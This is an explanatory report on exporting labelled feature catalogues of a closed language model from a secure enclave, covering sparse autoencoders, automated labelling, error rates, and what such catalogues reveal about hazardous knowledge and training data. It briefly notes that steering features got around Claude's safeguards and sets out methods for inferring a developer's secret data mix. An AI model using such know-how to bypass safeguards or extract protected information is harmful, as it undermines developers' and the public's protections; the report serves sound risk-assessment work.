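# What labelled feature dictionaries reveal about a closed model's dangerous knowledge and training data

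## What a feature catalogue contains and why exporting one raises a question

A language model is a network of numerical weights that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A model is closed if its developer does not release the weights, and developers' strongest models are often closed. Outsiders can send a closed model prompts and read the replies, but they cannot examine the computation in between. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies this computation, therefore needs either open models or special access. One form of special access is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which outsiders can study a closed model but take out only approved results.

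Suppose a researcher who has worked in such an enclave for some weeks asks to take out a feature catalogue. The catalogue lists several million recurring patterns in the model's internal activity, each with a short English description of the kind of text on which it occurs. It contains no weights and none of the model's replies to prompts. Whoever approves exports still has to decide whether it is harmless, because a list of everything the model has a pattern for could disclose things that the developer or the public has good reason to keep inside the enclave.

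### From text to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. As it processes a token, each layer adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The values in that list at a given layer are called an activation. They encode what the model has computed so far about the token and its context, but nobody can read them directly.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why labelling a model's neurons, the computing units inside each layer, one at a time looked unpromising. In a small language model, a single neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers instead wrote each activation as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of many possible directions, called features, with only a few of the weights above zero at any one token. There can be far more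 features than the activation has entries, because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to each other, and because few features are active together.

The tool that finds the directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a large sample of activations. The best-known application to a closed model is by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes how active each feature *i* is:

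fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features that are left:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and c is another learned offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over the sample:

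loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term penalizes all feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything.

A made-up example shows the trade-off between error and penalty. The activation is (3.1, 1.2, 1.5). One feature, active on bridges, has the direction (1, 0, 0), and another, active on San Francisco, has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). With the bridge feature at 3, the San Francisco feature at 2 and the offset c at zero, the decoder returns (3, 1.2, 1.6), a squared error of 0.02. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 2.5 and the loss is 2.52. Dropping the San Francisco feature would cut the penalty by 1.0 but raise the error to 3.70, for a loss of 5.20. Adding a third feature to remove the last 0.02 of error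 would add about 0.07 to the penalty, so it would also raise the loss. The activation is therefore described by two features, bridge and San Francisco, with a small remainder that no feature covers.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

A dictionary is the full set of features that one SAE has learned, stored as numerical vectors. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Many of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Only the live features can have a meaningful record in a catalogue.

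| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The dictionaries therefore miss up to 35% of the variance at that layer. They also miss what the other layers represent, except for content that passes through the middle one. The team thought it quite likely that finding every feature would take orders of magnitude more features than they had.

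A larger dictionary also gives finer labels. One San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M. By choosing the size of the SAE, the researcher also chooses how specific the exported records will be, so a model has no single fixed catalogue.

### One record, field by field

The best-known record from the 34M dictionary is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In catalogue form it would look roughly like this.

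| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 34M/31164353 |
| Label | Golden Gate Bridge |
| Example passages | "the Golden Gate bridge was protected at all times by a vigilant", and others like it |
| Activation density | the share of tokens, in some stated body of text, on which the feature is active |
| Vector (optional) | the direction dᵢ, with one number for each entry of the activation |

The number only identifies the feature, and most people would read the label. Because there are millions of features, a language model has to write each label after seeing text that activates the feature. A separate test then scores how well the label fits.

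Example passages are the evidence for a feature's label. Templeton and colleagues chose theirs from the twenty texts that activated each feature most strongly. They also collected random samples at weaker levels, where the bridge feature was active on other San Francisco landmarks. They searched for passages in two standard research datasets, The Pile (without its "books3" part) and Common Crawl, rather than in Anthropic's internal training data. That choice directly affects what the examples disclose, and a catalogue made inside an enclave need not follow it. Even public text can be awkward to reprint, because a passage includes whatever surrounds the relevant word. The published examples for a Los Angeles feature include telephone numbers and an email address.

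Activation density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. In the 34M dictionary, fewer than 300 of some 12 million alive features are active at a time, so the average feature is active on less than one token in 39,000. In the 1M dictionary, the figure is about one in 3,400. Individual features can be far above or below the average, and their densities depend on the text that the researcher ran through the model, so a density means little unless the catalogue identifies that text.

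The vector is the only field not meant for human readers. Anthropic treated Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary for safety and competitive reasons, so the paper omits the model's size, leaves the units off certain plots and uses a simplified tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) instead of the real one. Exporting the vectors would undo some of this secrecy, because each vector has as many entries as the residual stream is wide, and that width is one of the main numbers that determine a model's size.

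### Catalogue, dictionary and activation log

The catalogue, the dictionary behind it and the record of what happens on a particular prompt are easy to confuse, and a decision that is sensible for one can be wrong for another.

The catalogue is static text. Anyone can read and search it without having the model.

The dictionary is a set of large matrices, and its main uses require access to the model's activations. With that access, a researcher can detect a feature in new text or hold it at a chosen strength while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. The same technique, used on other features, got around the model's safeguards. A person outside the enclave cannot do this to a closed model, but anyone who has the vectors can still compute which features are close to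 each other. Features with related meanings tend to point in similar directions, so those for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to the one for the bridge. The same computation finds the neighbours of a record whose label someone has blanked out.

An activation log lists which features are active on each token of a given text, and how strongly. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant had played basketball. The features that mattered most for the right answer were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, although the sentence doesn't mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers. A log like this comes close to tracing the model's intermediate steps, but it is cluttered with other features, and the Lakers feature was only the 70th most strongly active. Bricken and colleagues had already published a page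 for each feature of their small model, and a log of every feature active on each token of 25 texts.

For disclosure, a log differs greatly from a catalogue because it describes a particular prompt, which may be a customer's message or an internal document. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer technique that trains one language model to turn a single activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that one could infer from the context. They are much closer to a log than to a catalogue, so a rule written for catalogues would not be safe for them. A catalogue can still contain parts of a log, because researchers make it by logging activations over a huge body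 of text and keeping the most telling excerpts as examples.

### What might leak

Four kinds of disclosure are worth worrying about.

- **Dangerous capability.** The 34M dictionary contains a feature for the development of biological weapons, and a long run of such labels might look like an inventory of hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause mass harm. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the mere existence of a feature. Their comparison was with lying, where knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.
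- **Memorized documents.** A model can reproduce some of its training texts word for word or nearly so. If the example passages come from the training data, the catalogue may simply reprint parts of such a text, and a very narrow feature might point to one even without its passages.
- **Dataset composition.** Developers seldom publish what they trained on. A subject that is common in the data is likelier to get a feature of its own, so the list of labels, and the gaps in it, could be informative.
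- **Unreleased product behaviour.** An enclave may hold a model that is not yet on sale, and its features might reflect conduct that the developer has trained into it and not announced. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries are no test of this, as the model had been public for more than two months when the paper appeared.

Each case would harm different people. Weapons knowledge affects public safety, a memorized document may affect its author or the people named in it, and the other two are mostly the developer's commercial secrets. A developer could strongly want to block an export that poses no danger to anyone else, and an outside researcher could be careless about an export that endangers other people.

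### The return to neurons

The SAE is no longer the only way to get a labelled list. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons, which the field had given up on. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with public weights. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Neurons therefore described that behaviour as compactly as SAE features did, without requiring a second network to be trained.

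Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated from a preliminary audit of another open model, Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job. A 2023 project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on the chosen thresholds, but thresholds alone probably don't explain so large a gap. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents to run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and label them with written descriptions, and published a browsable atlas of neurons. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though closely related text would be a harder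 test.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also show that a label can miss part of what a neuron does. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" to the output both when the text concerns John the Ripper (a password-cracking program) and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, but the automated description of when the neuron is active leaves the name out. All of these results come from open-weight models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether they carry over to non-public architectures.

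Meanwhile, compiling a complete list of features has become somewhat less of a priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing whole models to monitoring what models compute without writing it down and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Research on SAEs has continued, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes a new variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

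A neuron catalogue has labels, passages and densities like an SAE catalogue, but two of its fields are more sensitive to export. A full list of neurons has as many records as the model has neurons, which reveals something of its architecture, whereas the researcher chooses how many features an SAE has. The vectors are also more sensitive because, unlike an SAE's, they don't come from separate training. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector is a column of one of the model's own weight matrices (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*), so exporting it exports part of the closed model.

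## How automated labels are written and how often they mislead

What a feature catalogue reveals depends largely on how often its labels are right. At one minute per label, it would take a full-time reader about a hundred years to check the alive features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary by hand, so language models usually grade the labels as well as write them.

In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI released a free pipeline for labelling features automatically. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, called Delphi.

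### From passages to a label

The pipeline starts by running a large body of text through the model and recording where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of public web text. The choice of text determines which features can get a label. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated on the web text, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. A catalogue made from ordinary web text may therefore leave out narrow, specialised features, so a missing label is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

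An explainer model, here Llama 3.1 70B, then reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Markers show which tokens the feature was active on, and numbers after each passage show how strongly. The explainer writes a short description of what the passages have in common. A million labels cost about $200 at the prices of the time. Features that depend on more than 32 tokens of text tend to get poor labels, a problem the team left for later work.

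A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Which error is more likely depends on which passages the explainer reads. If it reads only those where the feature is most active, the label is usually specific but doesn't fit passages where the feature is less active. If it reads passages from the whole range of activity, the label covers more but can be too vague to mean much.

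### Scoring by detection and fuzzing

To score a label, the pipeline treats it as a rule for predicting when the feature is active. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues tested labels on 100 passages in which the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 in which it was inactive. In the detection test, a scorer model reads the label and picks out the passages in which the feature is active. Guessing would get about half of these answers right. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the feature is active on the marked tokens.

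Detection penalizes narrow labels much more than broad ones, as a made-up calculation for the "stop" feature illustrates. Under the broad label, the scorer accepts all 100 active passages because they all contain "stop". If two of the 100 inactive passages also contain the word, the scorer wrongly accepts them, and the broad label scores 198 out of 200, or 99%. If half of the active passages have "won't" rather than "don't", the scorer misses those 50 under the narrow label, which scores 150 out of 200, or 75%.

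EleutherAI acknowledged in 2024 that randomly chosen passages are a poor test of whether a label is too broad. This matters especially for hazard labels. Suppose a feature is active only on news about the treaty that bans biological weapons, and its label is "biological weapons". Random web text hardly ever mentions biological weapons, so the label would get a nearly perfect score even though it makes the feature sound much more alarming than it is.

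Fuzzing should catch some of these errors, since the scorer has to find the right words and not only the right topic, but it did not work well in EleutherAI's early tests. For each tenth of the strength range, the team marked five passages correctly and two incorrectly, and the scorer almost always failed to recognise the incorrect ones. The team also asked a model to write new passages from a label alone, and for a significant fraction of labels these did not activate the feature.

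The scores carry some information. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An older and far more expensive method, in which a model predicts the feature's strength at every token, reached 0.60. Even the cheaper tests cost more than writing the labels. Paulo and colleagues' figures put detection with Llama at about $5,900 per million features, roughly thirty times the cost of the labels, so a researcher on a budget may well export labels without scores.

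### Features that act on the output

Detection and fuzzing both test how well a label predicts when a feature is active, but some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that pushes the model towards words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple theme. Its label got a detection score of only 0.6.

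For such features they added a separate test, intervention scoring. The model writes some text normally and some with the feature artificially turned up. A scorer model then reads both, and the score is the difference in how probable it finds the label *z*:

S = average log p(z | text with the feature turned up) − average log p(z | normal text)

Almost any feature looks meaningful when pushed hard enough, because the model starts to repeat the same few words. The team therefore compared features only when the pushes shifted the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. Features with poor fuzzing scores had slightly better intervention scores on average, so some catalogue records that look meaningless probably describe the model's output. A reader who wants to know how a product behaves could overlook these records.

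### Labels from the vector alone

A newer group of methods skips the passages. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, a paper from August, trained a language model to turn a feature's vector directly into a label. The model gets a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At one layer, the method adds the vector to the model's activations:

h′ = h + α n v̂

Here h is the activation at a token, v̂ is the feature's vector scaled to length one, n is the average length of the activations in that part of the prompt, and α sets the strength (0.2 by default). Training adjusts only the parts of the model after that layer, until they reproduce the existing labels of thousands of other features. A separate team developed a similar method, SAEExplainer, at about the same time.

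The best version used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 48,000 training labels. On features it had not seen, its labels agreed with the reference labels 52% and 56% of the time in two samples from the whole dictionary. Agreement was 81% in a third sample, made up of the low-numbered features that training prioritizes in this kind of SAE. Without the training on labels, agreement was below 3%. All the test features had passed a quality filter, so agreement would probably be lower on randomly chosen features. The reference labels could also be wrong, because they were written from passages in the usual way. For one feature, the reference label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new method produced "forever". The passages that activated the feature most strongly all contained the word "forever", so the new label is arguably better even though it counts as a disagreement.

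The method also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer, with 57% to 66% agreement. To label features of a different model, Meng and colleagues trained a small adapter that maps one model's activations onto the other's. Agreement was 32% to 49% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Training the adapter requires the other model's activations on ordinary text. For a closed model, those are available only inside the enclave, so a researcher there could use the method to label a dictionary quickly, but someone who obtained only the exported vectors could not use it in this form.

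### Checks against human judgment

In a 2026 comparison, Parkhamchuk and Payne read Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B and rejected 19 of them, or 38%. Only two of the 19 were factually wrong, such as "short substrings" for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u". Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, and three were correct but too wordy or unclear to be useful.

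They then built an AI agent that could form a hypothesis about a feature, test it on new text, turn the feature up or down, and revise the label. Human interpretability experts wrote labels for the same features with similar tools. The table gives average scores on 27 features. The embedding column uses a test that takes less compute and checks whether a label is more similar to passages that activate the feature than to passages that don't.

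| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The paper's summary compares 58% for the humans with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is for detection alone, while the other two figures are averages of all three tests. The humans' average across all three tests was about 68%, still the lowest score.

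Detection scores can reward labels that are easy to grade, so experts' lower scores don't show that they understand features less well than the pipeline does. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5%. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. Careful labels include the weaker activity, which makes up more than 98% of the total and is much noisier, and their qualifications are hard for a scorer model to apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found that a simple script, which tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one, beat both Delphi and the agent.

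The agent also cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Labelling 12 million features with it would cost roughly $5 million to $20 million, compared with about $2,400 for ordinary labels at the prices Paulo and colleagues quote, so catalogues of that size will rely on ordinary labels for the foreseeable future.

Another small test in 2026, on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B, had a much worse result. Labels written from each feature's five strongest passages scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing when tested on the next ten. Labels written from natural language autoencoder descriptions of the same activations did no better. Five passages are few to base a label on, and the result is hard to reconcile with an average detection score of 0.72 for the labels of a 32,000-feature SAE on the small open model Pythia 160M. Even in that larger sample, only a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8.

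Some labels mislead because the feature itself is hard to describe. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested 56 features of a very small model without using labels. A person saw five passages, four of which activated the feature, and had to find the odd one out. People succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% when the four passages came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features but below 30% on one in seven, where the passages had too little in common for any short label to be accurate.

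### Second meanings that the scores miss

A feature can also have two meanings when its label gives only one. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that activates on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, about one token in ten thousand. If the test passages are a random sample of text, probably none of them mentions either. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because "not active" is always the right answer. Delphi avoids this problem because half of its test passages activate the feature, but it can still miss a second meaning that is much rarer than the first.

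Zhang and Wang's test gives the scorer a label and three passages in which the feature has weak, medium and strong activity, and asks it to rank them by activity. To check the method, they built 80 artificial features and compared each correct label with one that swapped medium and strong activity. The ranking test scored the correct label higher in all 80 cases, while tests with yes-or-no answers did so in at most 22. The comparison favours the new test by design, because the swap does not change whether the feature is active.

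They then applied it to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. For the quarter of features that account for the largest share of total activity, 61.8% of the orderings were right, against 64.1% for the rest. This small gap is weak evidence about hazard features, which are rarely active and so seldom belong to the top quarter. The features in that quarter also had more near-duplicates, whose vectors point in almost the same direction. When features are near-duplicates, the number of records on a subject overstates the number of separate concepts the model has.

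### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

The studies so far assume that a well-labelled feature reflects something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A transformer is the kind of network that most language models use, and its weights are random numbers before training. The researchers trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the normal versions and versions with random weights. They then used Delphi's methods to label and score 100 features from each SAE.

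In the larger models, fuzzing scores were about the same for trained and untrained versions. As a control, replacing a trained model's input with fresh noise at every token lowered the scores almost to chance. The scores therefore do depend on structure, but that structure need not come from training. One plausible explanation is that text is already full of rare, distinct words, and a random network passes that structure on.

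Features from random models were mostly active on a single token, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs find something real in trained models. In a catalogue, the most doubtful records are those whose labels name a single word. A feature that is active on the word "virus" wherever it appears could come from a network that has learned nothing about viruses. A label for an abstract idea that can be worded in many ways is better evidence of something learned.

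Lan, Torr and colleagues responded with a direct comparison in a later version of *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They matched the features of a trained Pythia 70M with those of a copy whose weights were random, except for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). They paired features that were active on the same tokens, then discarded pairs that shared no leading word or responded mainly to punctuation and the like. Only about 1% of the pairs remained, and the overall similarity between the two sets was very low, so the features were quite different despite their equal scores.

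The reply is right but limited, and the 1% is less striking than it looks because Lan and colleagues had trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens. In their experiments, an average of 2% to 4% of pairs survived with SAEs of that quality, against 20% to 30% with better ones. They also tested only the smallest Pythia model, where the scores of Heap and colleagues already separated trained from random weights fairly well. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a large model, where the scores overlap.

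### A different list from every seed

A catalogue also depends on chance, because SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

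Between SAEs trained with different seeds, 42% of features were shared in a 32,000-feature SAE on Pythia 160M, and 30% in a 131,000-feature SAE on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. Some of the unshared features had excellent labels. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. Its closest match under the other seed had an average similarity of about 0.1 and a label about characters embedded in longer words.

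A second researcher in the same enclave, using the same model and text, could therefore export a noticeably different list. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries may vary less between random seeds than these figures suggest, because they are ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty, a type that varied less than the newer TopK SAEs. But the overlap between seeds shrinks as dictionaries grow, and the largest Claude dictionary is about 250 times the size of the Llama dictionary.

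Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The label scores did not rise with it, and in several settings the SAEs trained on less data scored higher. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a good average score whether the same records would appear again.

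Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the features that change with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in regions of the activation space that do recur across seeds. Different seeds seem to divide much the same content in different ways. If so, two labelled dictionaries of one model would probably cover similar broad topics, but it would be unwise to infer much from whether one very specific label is present.

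### False alarms in a very long list

Even a very accurate labelling method can produce mostly wrong answers when what it looks for is rare. Take a purely illustrative catalogue of 10 million features, of which 1,000 are truly about some hazard. Assume that all 1,000 get a correct label and that 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 get a hazard label by mistake. That makes about 10,000 false alarms. Someone who searched the catalogue for the hazard would find about 11,000 records, and the share of them that are right would be:

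1,000 / (1,000 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

The result depends heavily on the error rate, which is a guess.

| Other features with a false hazard label | False alarms | Hazard labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 1% | about 100,000 | 1% |

The label studies are too small to show which row is realistic. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 50 labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne read by hand would contain 0.05 false hazard labels on average, so finding none would be almost no evidence about the rate. Measuring a rate that low would take many thousands of labels, all checked by someone who knows the hazard.

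The example optimistically assumes that no genuine hazard feature gets a misleading label. If one in five did, a search would miss 200 of the 1,000 genuine features and still return all the false alarms, and the share of hazard labels that are correct would drop to about 7%.

A second check on the records that a search returns would remove many of the false ones. Suppose a search returns about 1,000 genuine records and 10,000 false ones, and the check keeps 90% of the genuine records and rejects 95% of the false ones. About 900 genuine and 500 false records would remain, raising the genuine share from 9% to 64%. The gain would be smaller if the check used the same passages as the original label, because it would repeat some of the same mistakes. A better check would use new text on closely related but harmless subjects, but that requires access to the model.

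## What the presence or absence of a concept says about the training data

If the labels are correct, someone with a catalogue of features could look up a subject, check whether it has its own feature, and try to estimate how common it was in the model's training data. Templeton and colleagues found a fairly regular link in Claude 3 Sonnet between how often a concept appears in text and whether it has a feature. This link is much more useful for predicting features from text than for inferring the text from features.

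### How common a concept has to be

The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They picked single-word names that have few other common meanings and range from very common to very rare.

For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase ending in the concept's name and noted the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. A label about mid-20th century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman would fail, but it would just pass if it said "especially" instead.

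The team estimated how common each concept was by counting its name, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAE's training data. The count is crude because it includes the verb "lead" along with the metal and misses any name followed by a comma or a full stop.

Common names almost always had a feature, and rare ones mostly did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a feature passed 50% at a frequency "consistently slightly lower than the inverse of the number of alive features", or just under 1/N, where N is that number. For the 34M dictionary, with about 12 million alive features, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. The threshold was similar for all four categories. Rescaling the frequencies by N made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide in a single S-shape on a logarithmic scale.

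The paper's tentative explanation is Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the nth most frequent item is about 1/n as frequent as the first. The millionth feature would then represent a concept ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth feature does. A dictionary would need about a billion alive features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

### The missing London boroughs

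Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. In the 34M dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, so roughly 13 boroughs that the model could list had no feature of their own.

A model can represent a concept without a dedicated feature by combining several broader ones. The paper's example is New York City, which a model could specify with one feature for large non-capital cities and another for New York State. A dictionary may also lack features for much of a model's rarer knowledge. In a July 2024 note, Chris Olah of Anthropic wrote that a dictionary with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so covering them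 would take at least a hundred times as many features. Without a breakthrough in method, researchers may never find features below some level of rarity.

A missing feature is therefore very weak evidence that the training data lacked a subject. In a trillion tokens of text, a concept at the threshold of the 34M dictionary would occur about 80,000 times. Suppose an auditor uses a catalogue to check whether a developer's filter removed all text about a dangerous technique. The filter could have missed tens of thousands of mentions, and the catalogue could still have no feature for the technique.

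### Turning the rule around

An outsider with all three Claude catalogues could turn the threshold into a rough estimate of frequency.

| Smallest dictionary with a feature for the concept | Alive features | Implied frequency in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.0 million | more than one mention in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4M | 2.7 million | between one in 2.7 million and one in 1.0 million |
| 34M | 11.7 million | between one in 12 million and one in 2.7 million |
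| None | – | less than one in 12 million |

A concept in the third row would have between about 80,000 and 370,000 mentions in a trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because the threshold only marks even odds, and concepts on either side of it are often exceptions.

A made-up curve with roughly the right shape shows how much this matters. Let the chance that a concept of frequency *f* has a feature be

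P = fN / (1 + fN)

This gives 50% at a frequency of 1/N, 91% at ten times that frequency and 9% at a tenth of it. The real curve may be steeper or shallower. The table applies the formula to a concept that has a feature in the 34M dictionary but not in the 4M one, treating the two dictionaries as independent.

| True frequency | Feature in 34M | No feature in 4M | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 11% | 97% | 10% |
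| One in 12 million | 50% | 82% | 41% |
| One in 5.7 million | 68% | 68% | 46% |
| One in 2.7 million | 82% | 50% | 41% |
| One in 300,000 | 98% | 10% | 10% |

The pattern is most likely for concepts whose frequency is inside the implied range, but it still occurs one time in ten at frequencies more than 300-fold apart. An estimate of a single concept's frequency should therefore span at least two orders of magnitude. It will also tend to be too high, because there are many more rare concepts than common ones and some rare concepts get a feature by chance.

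Comparing groups of concepts would be more informative. An outsider could choose 100 place names from each of two countries, all about equally common on the public web. If 60 names from one country had features and only 40 from the other did, the difference of 20 percentage points would be nearly three times its standard error of about 7. On the same made-up curve, the first group would be a little over twice as common in the training text. A developer that regards its mix of languages or subjects as a trade secret should worry more about this kind of comparison than about any single record.

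Even for groups, a difference could arise without any difference in frequency. The dictionaries come from separate training runs, and Paulo and Belrose found that changing the random seed alone can replace most of the features. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), a larger dictionary may also learn narrower combinations of concepts that a smaller one already had, instead of rarer concepts, because one combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones. A record found only in the 34M dictionary could therefore be a combination of two common concepts.

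The outsider also has less to go on than the research team, which could run a name through the model and see which features it activated. The outsider can only search the catalogue's labels, and will miss a borough whose feature is labelled "districts of south London". The catalogue may also omit some live features, because the ten-million-token test for dead features can rule out very rare ones. By simple probability, a feature that is active on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never appearing in ten million tokens, so the test is least reliable close to the threshold of the largest dictionary.

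### The SAE's text and the model's text

So far, "the text" has meant the SAE's training text, but the text the developer keeps secret is the model's training text. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Claude's pretraining data, and they say it is unclear whether the SAE's training data or the model's determines which concepts get features.

A concept probably has to occur often enough in the model's training data for the model to represent it, and often enough in the SAE's training data for the SAE to find its direction. A missing feature could therefore mean that either dataset lacked the concept. A feature that is present is somewhat better evidence about the model, but still uncertain, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights also produce features with good labels.

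An enclave researcher can train an SAE on text that has little in common with the developer's training data. In 2026, for example, the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, described SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Researchers had trained these SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million chatbot conversations. A catalogue of such an SAE would have many features for the topics those users asked about, so an outsider who applied the threshold rule to it would mostly learn about the users.

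The text used to train an SAE affects which features it learns. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had models generate their own SAE training text, prompted only with the marker that opens a document. They reasoned that a model's free output should resemble its training data. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, pairs of SAEs with different seeds shared 29% of their features when trained on the model's own text and 13% when trained on a collection of instructions and answers, which differs a good deal from the model's training data.

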